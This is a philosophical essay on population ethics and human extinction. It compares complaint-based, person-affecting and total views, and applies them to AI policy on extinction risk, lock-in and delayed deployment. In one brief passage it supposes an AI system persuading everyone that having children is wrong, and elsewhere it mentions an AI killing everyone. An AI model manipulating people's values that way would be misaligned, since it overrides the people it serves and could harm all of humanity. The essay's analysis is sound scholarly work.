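According to the procreation asymmetry, miserable lives count against a future, but happy lives do not count in its favour. Suppose that 1 per cent of later people would live at −30 and that nothing else about their future matters. Every hundred people would then add 30 points of complaint, and the total would pass 400 billion after about 1,330 billion births, which would take a little over ten thousand years at today's rate of 128 million a year.

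The tipping point is the total loss to living people divided by the average complaint of a later person. The table shows this for the police state described earlier, where one person in twenty has a life worth −20, and the free state, where one in a thousand does. The last column assumes the gentlest ending considered, in which births stop and each living person loses only 1 point.

| | Average complaint per later person | Later people needed to favour extinction if each living person loses 50 | The same if each loses 1 |
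| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 per cent at −30 | 0.3 | 1,330 billion | 27 billion |
| Police state | 1 | 400 billion | 8 billion |
| Free state | 0.02 | 20,000 billion | 400 billion |

Most people would agree that extinction is better than a future in which nearly everyone is miserable, but it is much harder to believe that the happiness of those who aren't miserable makes no difference. With 1 per cent of people at −30, the tipping point is 1,330 billion people whether the rest live at 20 or at 1,000. The police state reaches its tipping point sooner than the free state, as it should, but both rank below extinction if they last long enough.

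The ranking also affects ordinary decisions about risk. Suppose safety research would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and survival would lead to 5,000 billion people, 1 per cent of them at −30. The research is worth 4 billion points to the living, but it adds 15 billion points of expected complaints from people who might otherwise never exist. Someone who minimises total complaints would have to oppose the research even if it were free.

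Comparing complaints one at a time doesn't reliably avoid ranking extinction above a degraded future. In the first row of the table, survival ranks higher because a living person's loss of 50 is greater than the complaint of a later person whose life is worth −30. But if even one later person had a life worth −60, hers would be the strongest complaint, and extinction would rank higher no matter how few people followed us. A long future would probably include someone like her.

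Parfit thought that some pessimists, saddened by the suffering in most people's lives and unwilling to inflict it on others, once had a fairly plausible case for having no children. He replies that our successors could prevent most human suffering. This is a good answer to someone who weighs the suffering against the rest of life. If only the suffering counts, preventing most of it merely raises the number of future people above which extinction ranks higher than survival. Cutting the share of miserable lives from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises that number to about 13.3 trillion. If there will be 500 trillion future people, as Sagan estimated, survival ranks higher only if fewer than one in 37,500 of them has a life at −30.

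Meacham's theory has this problem too. Besides the three replies described earlier, he offers a cleaner test case. A deity can bring about one of two outcomes, both full of well-off people who will go on having descendants. One outcome also contains an extra pair, a person as happy as you like and a person whose life is barely not worth living. Under his theory, the deity should leave the pair out, and in this version of the case he no longer thinks leaving them out is wrong.

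The test case removes distractions, but it doesn't involve extinction, because a flourishing population exists whether or not the deity gives up one happy life to prevent one slightly bad one. Pummer keeps the stakes large by imagining a button that would create billions of very happy people on a distant planet, along with one person whose life is marginally miserable. He thinks pressing it is permissible. Meacham's theory forbids it if nobody else is affected, because leaving the planet empty harms no one.

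One of Meacham's earlier replies, which uses expected welfare, would permit pressing the button if nobody could tell who would be miserable. But it would also permit too much else. If we leave out the placid class, each future subject of the police state has a 5 per cent chance of a life at −20 and otherwise has a life at 24. Her expected welfare is 21.8, so on this reply founding the state on an empty planet would harm no one, provided that the founders had not yet decided whom to imprison.

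Pummer thinks suffering inside good lives also counts. If it does, and happiness could not justify it, the tipping point would come much sooner. A citizen of the free state has 8 points of suffering in her lifetime, so 50 billion citizens, or about 390 years of births, would be enough to favour extinction. Benatar would welcome that conclusion. It rests on what Pummer calls Same-Life Antinatalism, the claim that it is wrong to create someone whose life contains any suffering if the alternative is to create nobody. Pummer finds this claim deeply implausible and avoids it by appealing to his permitting reasons.

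### Good lives that could have been better

Even if every later life is good, complaints can still add up, because on Curran's test a person with welfare of 20 has a complaint if she could have had 60. In *Rethinking the person-affecting principle*, Ross (2015) criticised several versions of Larry Temkin's narrow view. One of Ross's objections, which Thornley cites, is that a theory can give us reason to prefer that someone never exist rather than live a life we could have improved. Horton's phrase "backfiring complaints" describes the same problem from that person's perspective, as when Amy's complaint ruled out her own existence.

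Meacham discusses an example that he calls Asymmetric Creation and credits to James Patten. We can create nobody, two people with well-being levels of 5 and 10, or two people with levels of 6 and 9. His rules pair the person at 5 with the person at 6, and the person at 10 with the person at 9. Whichever pair we create, one person is a point worse off than her counterpart in the other pair, so either option does 1 unit of harm. Creating nobody does no harm, so his theory requires it.

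He suspects that we resist this verdict because we may create either couple when the only alternative is nobody, and we assume that we still may when all three options are available. To show that such permissions can lapse when options are added, he describes a choice between a couple at 5 and 10 and a couple at 10 and 20. Creating the worse-off couple is clearly wrong there, though it would have been permissible if the better-off couple had not been an option. He is right to question the assumption, but his case differs from Asymmetric Creation in an important way. In his case, the couple at 10 and 20 is a better choice that we are free to make, whereas in Asymmetric Creation each couple rules out the other and we are free to create neither.

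Thornley gives a version that doesn't depend on matching, because the same two people exist under both options that create anyone. We can create nobody, create Amy at 99 and Bobby at 100, or create Amy at 100 and Bobby at 99. He adds that a woman in the early stages of a pregnancy with twins is arguably in this position, since she would have to divide her time and money between them, and each could have had more. Even if she shares equally and both twins have 99.5, each has a complaint of half a point, and the total is still 1. So anyone who adds up complaints and gives no weight to good lives must say that having twins is wrong unless somebody would lose by not having them.

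### A worked ranking

The same structure can make extinction rank highest in large-scale cases, even though every living person would lose heavily by it. Suppose that 100 billion people follow us and that AI systems will produce a fixed amount of wealth for them. In future B, half of them live at 60 and the other half at 20. In future C, the two halves swap levels. The same 100 billion people would exist in both futures, which are not the Futures B and C compared earlier.

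| | Loss to each of the 8 billion living | First 50 billion later people | Second 50 billion later people | Total complaints | Largest complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | 50 | — | — | 400 billion | 50 |
| Future B | 0 | 60 | 20 | 2,000 billion | 40 |
| Future C | 0 | 20 | 60 | 2,000 billion | 40 |

If B were the only alternative to extinction, nobody in B would have a complaint, and we would have to choose B. Once C is available, each person at 20 in B could have had 60, so complaints in B total 2,000 billion points. The total is the same in C, which leaves extinction with the smallest total. Each later person adds 20 points on average, so extinction has the smallest total whenever more than 20 billion people would follow us. At today's birth rate, that many people would be born in about 156 years. Choosing extinction benefits nobody who would have lived in B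 or C, and each living person loses 50 points.

Sharing the wealth equally would put everyone at 40. But each of the 100 billion people could have had 60 under another option, so each has a complaint of 20, and the total is again 2,000 billion. Complaints would disappear only if everyone could have 60 at once, and there isn't enough wealth for that. Adding more options can't reduce the complaints against B or C either, because a new option may raise the best life available to someone but can't lower it.

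If we compare only the largest single complaints, survival ranks above extinction, because a living person's complaint of 50 against extinction is greater than a later person's complaint of 40 against survival. Equal sharing widens the margin by cutting the largest complaint against survival to 20, while leaving the total unchanged. But if people would otherwise die out in a way that took only 1 point from each living person, even the complaints of 20 under equal sharing would be larger, and extinction would rank higher.

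### Different people in each future

The ranking holds only if the same people exist in B and C. If governments had to choose today between two paths that each last for centuries, practically everyone in B would exist only because B was chosen. On a narrow view, those people have no complaint, so extinction loses its advantage over B.

With the two halving times invented earlier, between about 185 million and 1.85 billion later people would exist on either path. Half of them would have a complaint of 40 points, for a total of 3.7 billion if identities change quickly and 37 billion if they change slowly. Both totals are far below the 400 billion that the living would lose. In a painless childless ending, the living would lose 8 billion points in all, so that ending would be better than survival if identities change slowly and worse if they change quickly. It would be strange for the value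 of human survival to depend on how fast identities change.

Future people can still have complaints about later choices, because officials a century from now will divide resources among people who already exist. If ten billion people are alive and officials give half of them 60 and the other half 20, when they could have swapped the two groups, each person who gets 20 has a complaint of 40 points. That adds up to 200 billion points per generation, so two generations would have as much to complain about as everybody alive today would if humanity ended.

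Whether these complaints count against surviving now depends on whether today's decision-makers must consider complaints against other people. Later officials could not escape the complaints by ending humanity, because killing people would give those people much larger ones. Only today's decision-makers could prevent the complaints by ensuring that these people never exist. On a strict version of Curran's test, the complaints would not be against today's decision-makers. If they cannot control how later officials will divide the wealth, a person at 20 could not have had 60 under any option open to them. She can complain about the officials but not about her ancestors' decision to have children. A theorist who thinks we should minimise all the complaints that will ever arise, whomever they are against, cannot set hers aside in this way.

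Someone who could control the later choices would have no such defence either. The mother of twins will divide her time between them herself. A constitutional AGI that governed for centuries would be in a similar position, and so would a developer with a stock of digital minds whose starting states were already saved. The developer could run the same minds with half at 60 and half at 20, or swap the two halves, so each mind at 20 would have an ordinary complaint from the start.

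Matching different people across futures can restore complaints even about early choices, though not in this example. Meacham's rules use whichever pairing gives the least harm, so they match people at 60 in B with people at 60 in C, and people at 20 with people at 20. Nobody loses anything, and both futures are permissible. Complaints arise only if the two distributions differ, as they did when we compared Future A with a less equal future. If the alternative to B puts everyone at 45, the harm is 1,250 billion in B and 750 billion in the equal future. Extinction causes 400 billion, so it ranks best under these rules, as it would whenever the future population exceeded about 53 billion.

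### Comparing options two at a time

The worked ranking seems to go wrong by counting a person's complaint about missing C against B even when we compare B with extinction, in which she would have nothing. Abelard Podgorski's view avoids this by making every complaint relative to one alternative. Thornley sets out its rules in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*. A person who exists under both options can complain about the one that is worse for her. A person who exists under only one can complain about being created if her life is miserable. If her life is good, she provides an "answer", which cancels other people's complaints against that option up to the size of her welfare. An answer has no force when there are no complaints to cancel, so the view preserves the procreation asymmetry.

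One option defeats another if it leaves a smaller total of unanswered complaints when we compare the two. It covers the other if it also defeats everything the other defeats, and an option is permissible if nothing covers it. In the worked example, these rules give the result most people would want. When we compare extinction with B, extinction leaves the living with 400 billion points of unanswered complaint, while B leaves none, since the people at 20 cannot appeal to C in that comparison. B therefore defeats and covers extinction, as does C. Neither B nor C defeats the other, so governments may choose either.

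Happy lives also offset the complaints of people with miserable lives. If 99 per cent of people have a welfare level of 60 and 1 per cent have −30, then for every hundred people, 5,940 points of welfare offset 30 points of complaint.

A case that Pummer takes from Parfit shows why the answers are needed as well as the comparisons in pairs. We can create two of three people, at these levels:

| | Amy | Bobby | Carley |
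| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option 1 | 100 | 50 | — |
| Option 2 | — | 100 | 50 |
| Option 3 | 50 | — | 100 |

If complaints alone matter, Option 1 beats Option 3 for Amy's sake, Option 2 beats Option 1 for Bobby's, and Option 3 beats Option 2 for Carley's. Pummer mentions three ways to avoid concluding that all three are wrong, without choosing between them. We could treat the reasons against each option as equally strong, let the good lives offset the complaints, or choose whichever option loses by the least. The third doesn't help much if we can also create nobody, because on complaints alone no option beats that one. Podgorski and Teruji Thomas prefer roughly the second. On Podgorski's rules, Carley's good life, at 100, offsets Amy's complaint of 50, and the other complaints are offset in the same way, so every option is permissible.

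The answers can also excuse serious harm to people who would exist anyway. If we could lower Amy from 100 to 0 to create Bobby at 200, his answer of 200 would cancel her complaint of 100, and Podgorski's view would permit it. Few people who favour complaint theories would accept this. Thornley raises a different objection, which he calls the problem of impairable-life acceptance. Suppose we can either leave Amy at 100, or lower her to 0 and create Bobby at 2. Bobby's answer is too small to cancel Amy's complaint, so only the first option is permissible. But if we could also create Bobby alone at 1, the second option would become permissible, because it defeats this new option and the first does not.

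### Limiting which complaints count

Joe Horton instead restricts which complaints are reasonable. On his view, a person can reasonably object to an act only if she did not consent to it and some alternative would have been better for her. That alternative must also be one that would have given more total welfare to the people who now exist, and more total welfare to its own population than the act gave to the actual population. Nobody else could have reasonably objected to the alternative, with an exception for objections that depend on each other in a circle. Horton clarified the condition about populations after Thornley pointed out that its most natural reading would allow someone to create any number of people with terrible lives for no benefit.

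In the worked example, a person at 20 in B cannot reasonably object, because C has the same total welfare as B, 4,000 billion points. The living can reasonably object to extinction, so choosing extinction is wrong. In general, an objector needs an alternative with more total welfare, so nobody can reasonably object to the option with the highest total, at least if everyone affected lives at the same time. Horton's rule therefore can't require extinction as long as some populated future has the highest total.

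The rule achieves this by letting happy people fully outweigh miserable ones. Suppose we could create one person at −60 and 61 people at 1. The total is positive, and creating nobody would give less, so under the rule the miserable person has no reasonable objection. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each person's complaint matters separately.

Horton's rule also leaves part of the problem about improvable lives in place. In a case derived from Ross, we can create Amy at welfare level 1, create Amy and Bobby both at 1, or create Bobby alone at 100. If we create both, Bobby can object that he could have had 100, but Amy could not have had more than 1. So we may create Amy alone, but we may not create both. The opposite verdict seems to follow from the principle that an act must be permissible if it is better than a permissible act for some people and worse for no one. Horton rejects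 this principle. If we can create nobody, Amy at 1 or Amy at 100, we may create nobody, but it would be wrong to create her at 1, though the principle would permit it.

Thornley replies that the opposite verdict may be right even if the principle is false. He strengthens the case by raising Amy and Bobby to 49 each in the option that contains both. Horton's rule still permits creating Amy alone at 1 but not both at 49, because Bobby could have had 100 if created alone. Yet if both were created, Amy's life would be 48 points better and Bobby's would be just as good as hers. For decisions about the future, the rule would let a government bring about a small population with barely good lives but forbid a larger one with much better lives.

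### Happy lives that justify miserable ones

Like Pummer, Thomas thinks happiness can justify creating people without making it obligatory, but he considers only whether each life as a whole is good or bad. For the future with 1 per cent at −30, the happiness of the other 99 per cent could make survival permissible on either approach.

It may not be enough for people's happiness to make creating them permissible. In one of Pummer's examples, pressing a button would save Fred from a broken toe and also create Amy, who would have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering. We ought to press it. But if Amy's happiness only makes it permissible to create her, her suffering still outweighs Fred's broken toe, and we may leave him to break it. The problem is much worse with extinction. If 5,000 billion people would follow us and 1 per cent of them would live at −30, their complaints would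 total 1,500 billion points, compared with the 400 billion that the living would lose. The happiness of the other 99 per cent would make it permissible for us to survive, but it would also be permissible to let everyone alive die, unless their rights forbade it.

On Pummer's solution, Amy's happiness silences the reason that her suffering gives us not to create her, so we must save Fred's toe. If the happiness of the majority could silence the miserable minority's complaints in the same way, we would have to prevent extinction for the sake of the living. But it is easier to believe that Amy's sixty good years silence the reason given by six months of her own suffering than that they silence the reason given by someone else's.

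Pummer also takes this difference between persons seriously. Many people think it would be wrong to create Albert, who would have sixty years of happiness, if that meant also creating Zara, whose whole life would be six months of suffering. Pummer still rejects an absolute rule against such trades, since it would forbid creating billions of very happy people along with one marginally miserable person. He suspects that billions of very happy lives could justify creating someone who suffers for sixty years, but he thinks no number of marginally happy lives could.

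This distinction would rank some degraded futures below extinction and others above it, which is roughly what many people believe. Suppose that a good life can help to justify a miserable one only if it is at least half as good as the miserable life is bad. A future with 1 per cent of people at −30 would then be permissible if everyone else lived at 20, which is above the required 15. If everyone else lived at 10, no number of them would help, and a long enough future would rank below extinction. The drawback is that a small difference in welfare could reverse the ranking. Extinction could rank above a future in which everyone else lived at 14 but below one in which they lived at 16, and any other threshold would produce a similar jump.

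### Refusing some comparisons

On Johann Frick's approach, some reasons apply only to choices between possible people. His Selection Requirement, as Thornley quotes it, gives us a reason to create the person "for whom I can better satisfy the moral standard". Applied to whole populations, this would favour a future at 80 over a degraded one at 20, but it would give nobody a reason to prefer an empty future to either. A complaint theorist needs this limit in the early choices between different populations.

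Pummer doubts that the requirement fits a theory about particular people's objections. Creating Amy at 40 may do less well by Amy than creating Bobby at 60 would do by Bobby, but neither has anything to object to. The requirement also doesn't apply when Amy already exists and the only question is whether to create Bobby, and it doesn't address miserable lives, which can still make extinction rank higher.

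Ralf Bader's same-number utilitarianism, which Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* classifies as a person-affecting view, goes further. It ranks outcomes by total welfare when they contain the same number of people and treats them as incomparable otherwise. B and C are then equally good, and neither is better or worse than extinction. Complaints can't accumulate against a populated future, because it can't be compared with an empty one. Applied strictly, though, the rule can't even rank killing 8 billion people as worse than letting them live, since more people would exist if they survived. To avoid this, a defender would have to count the losses of the living separately.

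The rule also depends on how many people there are, which would be hard to determine if digital minds were copied. In the same paper, Thornley uses cases of fission, in which one person splits into two, to argue that person-affecting views must either face versions of the problems they were supposed to avoid or become much less person-affecting than they seem.

### Giving up the asymmetry

The most direct repair is to let happy lives count in a future's favour. Chappell (2016), in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, argues that the procreation asymmetry is intuitive only at first sight and loses its appeal on reflection. He thinks that common sense, once we have thought it through, contains no fundamental asymmetry of this kind, only similar-looking claims that follow from more familiar principles. (People's freedom to decide whether to have children would be an obvious candidate for such a principle.)

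A future with some miserable lives could rank above extinction even if happy lives got less than full weight. Suppose that in every hundred people, 99 have a welfare of 20 and one has a welfare of −30. The happy lives total 1,980 points against −30 for the miserable one, so a weight of just over 1.5 per cent on the happy lives would be enough to offset the misery, however many people followed us.

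If complaints about improvable lives count, later people's good lives need a much larger weight for survival to rank above extinction. In the worked example, B contains 2,000 billion points of complaint and 4,000 billion points of welfare, while the living would lose 400 billion through extinction. Survival ranks higher only if the welfare in later people's good lives counts for more than 40 per cent of its full value. At that weight, a couple would have a reason worth 32 points to have a child who would live at 80, which would outweigh a loss of 15 points to each of them.

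## Reasons against extinction that need no complainant

Counting happy lives in a future's favour is one way to rank survival above extinction, but it also gives couples a reason to have children they don't want. Philosophers who dislike that result have looked for other reasons against extinction. They can accept that people who never exist have no complaint and still think that humanity should not end, even painlessly and by choice. Their hardest case is the childless ending in which machines look after the last generation so well that each living person loses only 1 point. The living then have so little to complain about that nearly all of the objection must rest on something other than their complaints.

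### What the dead can ask of us

Beard and Kaczmarek, who proposed weak claims for possible people, also argue against extinction without relying on those claims. According to *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong our forebears who gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. This argument does have complainants, but they are dead. Parfit's No Complainants Claim allows that the dead can be wronged, so even someone who thinks every wrong needs a victim can accept the argument.

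Kaczmarek and Beard's main example in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* is a liver transplant. Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, and shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies four months later. Their principle is that if someone makes a great sacrifice beyond her duty, reasonably judging that this will let you achieve a greater good, you wrong her by failing to promote that good.

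Finneron-Burns argues in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that extinction would not betray our ancestors' trust, because betrayal requires a prior agreement and we have none with them. On her view, if I give my neighbours a million dollars, hoping that they will pay for their children's education, they do not betray me by buying a new kitchen. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that the neighbours do betray a trust but may be justified in doing so, because I trusted them to respond to moral reasons and not simply to carry out my wishes. Their reply is sensible, since otherwise our ancestors could bind us to their religions and empires.

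She also finds it unclear what counts as realising the full benefits of a sacrifice. They answer that sacrifices can be more or less worthwhile, with no cut-off. This answer removes the ambiguity but makes the reason hard to weigh. A soldier who died in 1944 has already helped give millions of people decades of freedom, and it is hard to say how much less worthwhile his death would become if humanity ended in 2146.

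Kaczmarek and Beard place two limits on what we owe the dead. Nobody's sacrifice can oblige you to make a greater one, and the obligation must broadly fit your long-term interests and your idea of a good life. If the soldier lost 40 points, the first limit would not excuse a couple who would lose 5 points each by having an unwanted child, but the second probably would. So the argument gives a government good reason to help people who want children, and much less reason to pressure those who don't.

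Finneron-Burns also objects that the argument assumes that creating happy people benefits them. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that it does, but they point out that they need only the benefit, not a duty to provide it. They also appeal to gratitude. Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov disobeyed military orders during false alarms and so helped to prevent nuclear war, and many people who would never have been born after such a war are grateful to them. A narrow theorist could say that these people are grateful on behalf of their parents, who would have died.

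### Unfinished business

In 1978 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote that it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped soon, because it includes unfinished long-term endeavours. He denied that the happiness of possible people gives us a reason to create them, and he regarded his wish for humanity to continue as a personal preference. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) tries to turn that preference into a reason others should recognise.

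The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of value. Some activities, such as making art, are worth continuing but have no goal that anyone could complete. Science does have such a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and each generation can bring it closer to completion. Knutzen calls the value of this progress progress-value. Progress has this value only if the goal is worthwhile, since there is no reason to finish a pointless project just because somebody started it.

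Only some goals can give humanity a reason to continue. Torres quotes the writer I. F. Clarke, who in 1971 listed world peace, universal prosperity and the rule of law among the things humanity had yet to achieve. Knutzen thinks that justice is a reason to treat people well if they exist, but not a reason for people to exist. But finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere could be a reason for humanity to continue.

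Knutzen thinks scientific progress can matter even when it doesn't make lives better. Suppose one future has 1,000 billion people at a welfare level of 60 who learn nothing new, and another has 500 billion people at the same level who work out the fundamental laws of physics. The first has twice the total welfare, but Knutzen would call the second more meaningful, and thinks that gives us some reason to choose it.

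Knutzen also raises a good objection. People would have no reason to form a chain of lights across the Earth that would look beautiful from space if nobody would ever see it and taking part did nothing for anyone. Future achievements that improve no one's life may seem equally pointless. Knutzen replies that science is organised around something worth having, and people can share in it and care about it, as members of a relay team care about a race that others will finish. This answers the comparison with the lights but, as Knutzen admits, it will not persuade someone who thinks only welfare matters.

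This reason against extinction would also stop applying if humanity finished its worthwhile projects. Knutzen accepts this because other reasons may remain. But advanced AI could make that happen much sooner. If AI systems completed the sciences within a few decades, people considering whether to end humanity by having no children could say that the work was done. If AI systems without experiences completed the sciences after humans had died out, it is doubtful that anybody would understand the results.

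### What the living care about

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) starts from what living people already value. By "afterlife" he means other people living on after we die. He imagines that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your death, and then, borrowing from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, that everyone has become infertile. Neither event would shorten your life, but Scheffler thinks many activities would come to seem less worthwhile. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists medical research, political reform and environmental protection among these activities, and possibly even music and the pleasures of food.

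He also thinks that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last, so anyone who values friendship or singing already has a reason to want people to exist later. According to Greaves's review of his 2018 book on future generations, he divides our reasons for caring about later people into those of interest, love, valuation and reciprocity, and objects that utilitarians present this concern as only a moral duty.

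Other philosophers doubt that so much would lose its value. Harry Frankfurt replied that we would still care about comfort, pleasure and whatever else we value for its own sake. People could also choose projects they can finish in their lifetimes. Hiller argues that Scheffler commits a fallacy in concluding that the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. We find it easier to live knowing that we will die than we would knowing that humanity will end, but that may only be because we have had more practice.

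These objections don't refute the more modest claim that people value things whose survival depends on later generations. That claim is harder to apply to the childless ending because people's values can change. If an AI system persuaded everyone that having children is wrong, they might stop caring whether anything outlasted them. Scheffler's defenders can reply that we should judge this prospect by the values we have now, much as someone might object to a drug that would make her indifferent to her friends.

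### Keeping responsibility in the world

The philosopher Hans Jonas objected to extinction for a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. As Torres explains his view, humans are the only creatures we know of who can take moral responsibility for what they do, so a world without us would contain no morality. Jonas concluded that our actions must not destroy the future possibility of life with this capacity, even if everyone agreed to the extinction and it were painless.

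Knutzen's point about justice is also the main objection to Jonas. Moral duties tell people how to behave, and nobody would be violating them in an empty world, just as nobody would be breaking the rules of chess if everyone gave up the game. Jonas can reply that the duty to prevent extinction falls on us, who are already responsible, and that it protects the capacity for responsibility rather than any particular rule. This reply will not persuade someone who values that capacity only for the good it does.

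The number of people makes no difference to this duty, because a thousand responsible people would preserve morality as well as ten billion. Artificial minds would presumably be enough too if they could understand a duty and choose whether to obey it, but a system that merely carried out its training would not.

### How many lives extinction would prevent

The most familiar reason against extinction is that it would prevent an enormous number of good lives. Boonin's distinction between a bad outcome and a wrong act lets someone call this loss bad without holding that possible people have a complaint. To conclude that causing extinction is wrong, they also need a further premise, for instance that it can be wrong to make things vastly worse even if we wrong nobody.

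Estimates of the number of lives vary by more than forty orders of magnitude. Torres cites Sagan's 500 trillion, and also the estimates of longtermists (people who think that affecting the far future is a key moral priority), who imagine digital people living in simulations on planet-sized computers. The table adds a much more modest estimate, in which humanity lasts another 10,000 years at today's birth rate. It shows how many future lives we could expect to gain by cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point:

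| Assumption | Future people | Expected gain from a one-point cut | Needs digital people? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 more years at today's birth rate | 1.3 trillion | 13 billion | No |
| Sagan: ten million years on Earth | 500 trillion | 5 trillion | No |
| The Milky Way, for one century | 10^45 | 10^43 | Yes |
| The whole universe | 10^58 | 10^56 | Yes |

The same cut would save about 83 million of the people alive today, on average. So if future lives get full weight, they outweigh present lives even on the most modest estimate, without counting digital people. Digital people matter when the stakes have to justify acting on tiny probabilities. A one in a trillion reduction in risk would gain about one life on the modest estimate, 500 on Sagan's, and 10^46 on the largest. Even if there were only a one in a billion chance that digital people could exist and be happy, the last figure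 would still be 10^37.

Relying on digital people also weakens the case against replacing humans. If nearly all the lives at stake are digital, happy artificial successors could supply nearly all the value, and human extinction would be a minor loss by comparison. The argument depends on those lives being good, too. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen observes that even if we are confident survival is good, how much priority to give it may depend on exactly how good it is. He mentions that we might share the future with artificial minds while viewing them mainly as tools. If 10^58 such minds had even slightly negative welfare, the same arithmetic would count just as heavily in favour of extinction.

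### Blaming the agent

Someone who finds these losses too abstract can look at the people who make the decision. Bramble argues in *The Defective Character Solution to the Non-Identity Problem* that acts such as Wilma's are wrong just when, and because, they reflect a morally dubious trait in the person who performs them. He imagines that by a fluke Wilma's child is born healthy, or that she tries to conceive and fails. Her reasons are the same in each case, and her decision seems equally wrong, even though in the last case there is no child she could have wronged.

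Wilma might wrongly believe that she is making a particular child worse off, in which case she is willing to harm others for a trivial gain. Or she might be too self-absorbed to have thought about it. In the difficult case, Wilma is about to take the pills when a trainee doctor explains the non-identity problem, and she calls it fabulous news and conceives at once. Bramble thinks that this Wilma is emotionally cold, since most people would still mind the thought of their child having a serious disability. Coldness cuts a person off from close relationships and great art, and she may make others colder too, because emotions spread between people.

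Careless AI developers often fit this account well. Suppose an executive skips safety tests to beat a rival, believing that the same people will live two centuries from now whatever she does. She is willing to hurt them, and she is equally at fault even if the system never fails. Ministers would be like the cold Wilma if they cheered when they learned that their careless handling of the AI transition would change who was born.

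But a developer can also be careless without having a bad character. She might launch a system at a 20 per cent risk because she is desperate to save some of the 170,000 people who die each day, while her rival might launch the same system at the same risk out of greed. On Bramble's view only the rival acts wrongly, which gives little help to a regulator who has to license the system rather than its maker. Competition could also make a company reckless even if each of its engineers is conscientious, and it is unclear whose character would then be at fault.

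Critics also say that the wrongness of an act should give us a reason not to do it, based on its consequences. Bramble answers that cold or selfish decisions usually set a bad example, which is worse for existing people. He accepts that a cold but solitary Wilma, who influences nobody, acts wrongly and yet may have no reason to wait. This is a large concession in the case of extinction. If the last generation stops having children out of indifference, there will soon be nobody left to influence, and if it does so out of compassion, it may have no bad trait at all.

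Bramble's second-best solution is that the agents have bad characters but do not act wrongly. He borrows the idea from Thomas Hill, who describes a wealthy man asphalting over a beautiful garden. Bramble adds that no passer-by could see the garden, so the man makes nobody else worse off. Bramble suspects that the choice between his two solutions hardly matters, but it would matter in AI policy, where laws mostly prohibit acts.

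### Acting before the theories agree

None of these arguments has convinced everyone, but governments can't wait for philosophers to agree. Carey (2022), in *Circumventing the Non-identity Problem*, proposes that they don't have to. If a teenager promises his mother that he will do his homework before dinner, and separately promises his father, either promise would be enough to oblige him. Carey calls this moral overdetermination. Similarly, someone who is sure he shouldn't steal from Betty, but can't explain why, can act on a promise he made to Charlie not to. This works only if each reason is sufficient by itself and a single act satisfies them all. He must also know what his strongest reason requires, though not why.

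Carey's example of a weaker reason is people's interest in being able to choose to raise a child with a good chance of a fully flourishing life. He imagines generations A to Z, of which A, B and C are alive now. Under some policy, generation Y will be unable to raise such children. Its members therefore lack part of a fully flourishing life, so their parents in generation X could not raise fully flourishing children either. The same reasoning leads back to generation C, whose members already exist and can complain in the ordinary way.

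The argument seems weak when the chain of generations is long. If each generation loses half as much as the one after it, a loss of 60 points to generation Y becomes about 0.00001 points for generation C. Carey avoids this by treating the ability as something a person either has or lacks. That seems to imply that a medieval family could not flourish fully if slave traders were going to capture its descendants centuries later. He does say that our obligations weaken with distance, and that the living may put their own basic needs first.

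His general argument does not depend on this example, because any of the other reasons could take its place, but at least one reason must be strong enough. Knutzen allows that welfare might almost always outweigh the reason to finish our projects, and Kaczmarek and Beard limit what the dead can ask. Several weak reasons might still add up to a strong one, but only if they are all correct. Overdetermination requires only one reason that is both correct and sufficient.

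### Three AI policies

The theories can be compared on three policies: reducing extinction risk, preventing lock-in, and delaying the deployment of a powerful system by ten years.

| | Preventing extinction | Preventing lock-in | Delaying deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints of living people | For, but weakly if the ending is painless | For, on behalf of the first subjects | Depends on how quickly the risk falls |
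| Duties to the past | For | For, where earlier people sacrificed themselves for freedom | For, if it makes extinction less likely |
| Unfinished projects | For, until we finish them | For, if the order would stop research | For, if it makes extinction less likely |
| Scheffler's attachments | For | Could go either way | For, if it makes extinction less likely |
| Jonas | For | For, if nobody could change the order | For, if it makes extinction less likely |
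| Total value | For, if future lives are good on average | For, unless the order makes survival much likelier | For, if it makes extinction even slightly less likely |
| Bramble | Against causing it from a bad motive | Against founders with bad motives | Against haste from a bad motive |

Preventing extinction has the broadest support, except from Benatar and anyone who minimises the total of all future complaints. Since an AI system that killed everyone would also wrong billions of living people, a government can act against that danger without settling any of the disputes above. The theories still differ on how much to spend. Jonas would be satisfied once a small responsible population was safe, but someone who accepts the largest estimates of future lives would spend almost any amount on a tiny further reduction in risk.

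Agreement about lock-in is weaker. Knutzen points out that Scheffler's view puts no value on cultural change as such, so people attached to their present way of life might welcome an order that preserved it for ever. Policies against extinction and policies against lock-in can also conflict. A world authority strict enough to stop anyone from building dangerous AI might itself become permanent. Suppose life under it is worth 24, as it is for Mina, and life in a free state is worth 56. If the authority would certainly survive and the populations are equal, someone who adds up welfare will prefer the authority whenever free societies have less than a 43 per cent chance of surviving. Jonas could not accept a trade in which an automated order left nobody able to take responsibility for anything. Carey's condition fails here, because no single act satisfies all the reasons.

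The theories disagree most about delay when safety research is slow. Suppose that the risk of extinction starts at 20 per cent and research removes only 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year. A ten-year delay reduces the risk to about 18.1 per cent. With Bostrom's 1,400-year lives and the actual death rate, the average living person could expect 1,120 years from an immediate launch but only about 1,074 after the delay. On Sagan's estimate, the same delay would add more than 9 trillion future lives on average. Duties to the past, unfinished projects and Jonas's imperative also favour waiting, since a ten-year delay would do little harm to any of them.

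If research removed 10 per cent of the risk each year, the average living person would also gain from waiting, and most of the theories would support waiting, though the frailest people would still object. Whether overdetermination can justify a delay therefore depends less on philosophy than on how fast researchers can make the system safer, which nobody knows in advance.
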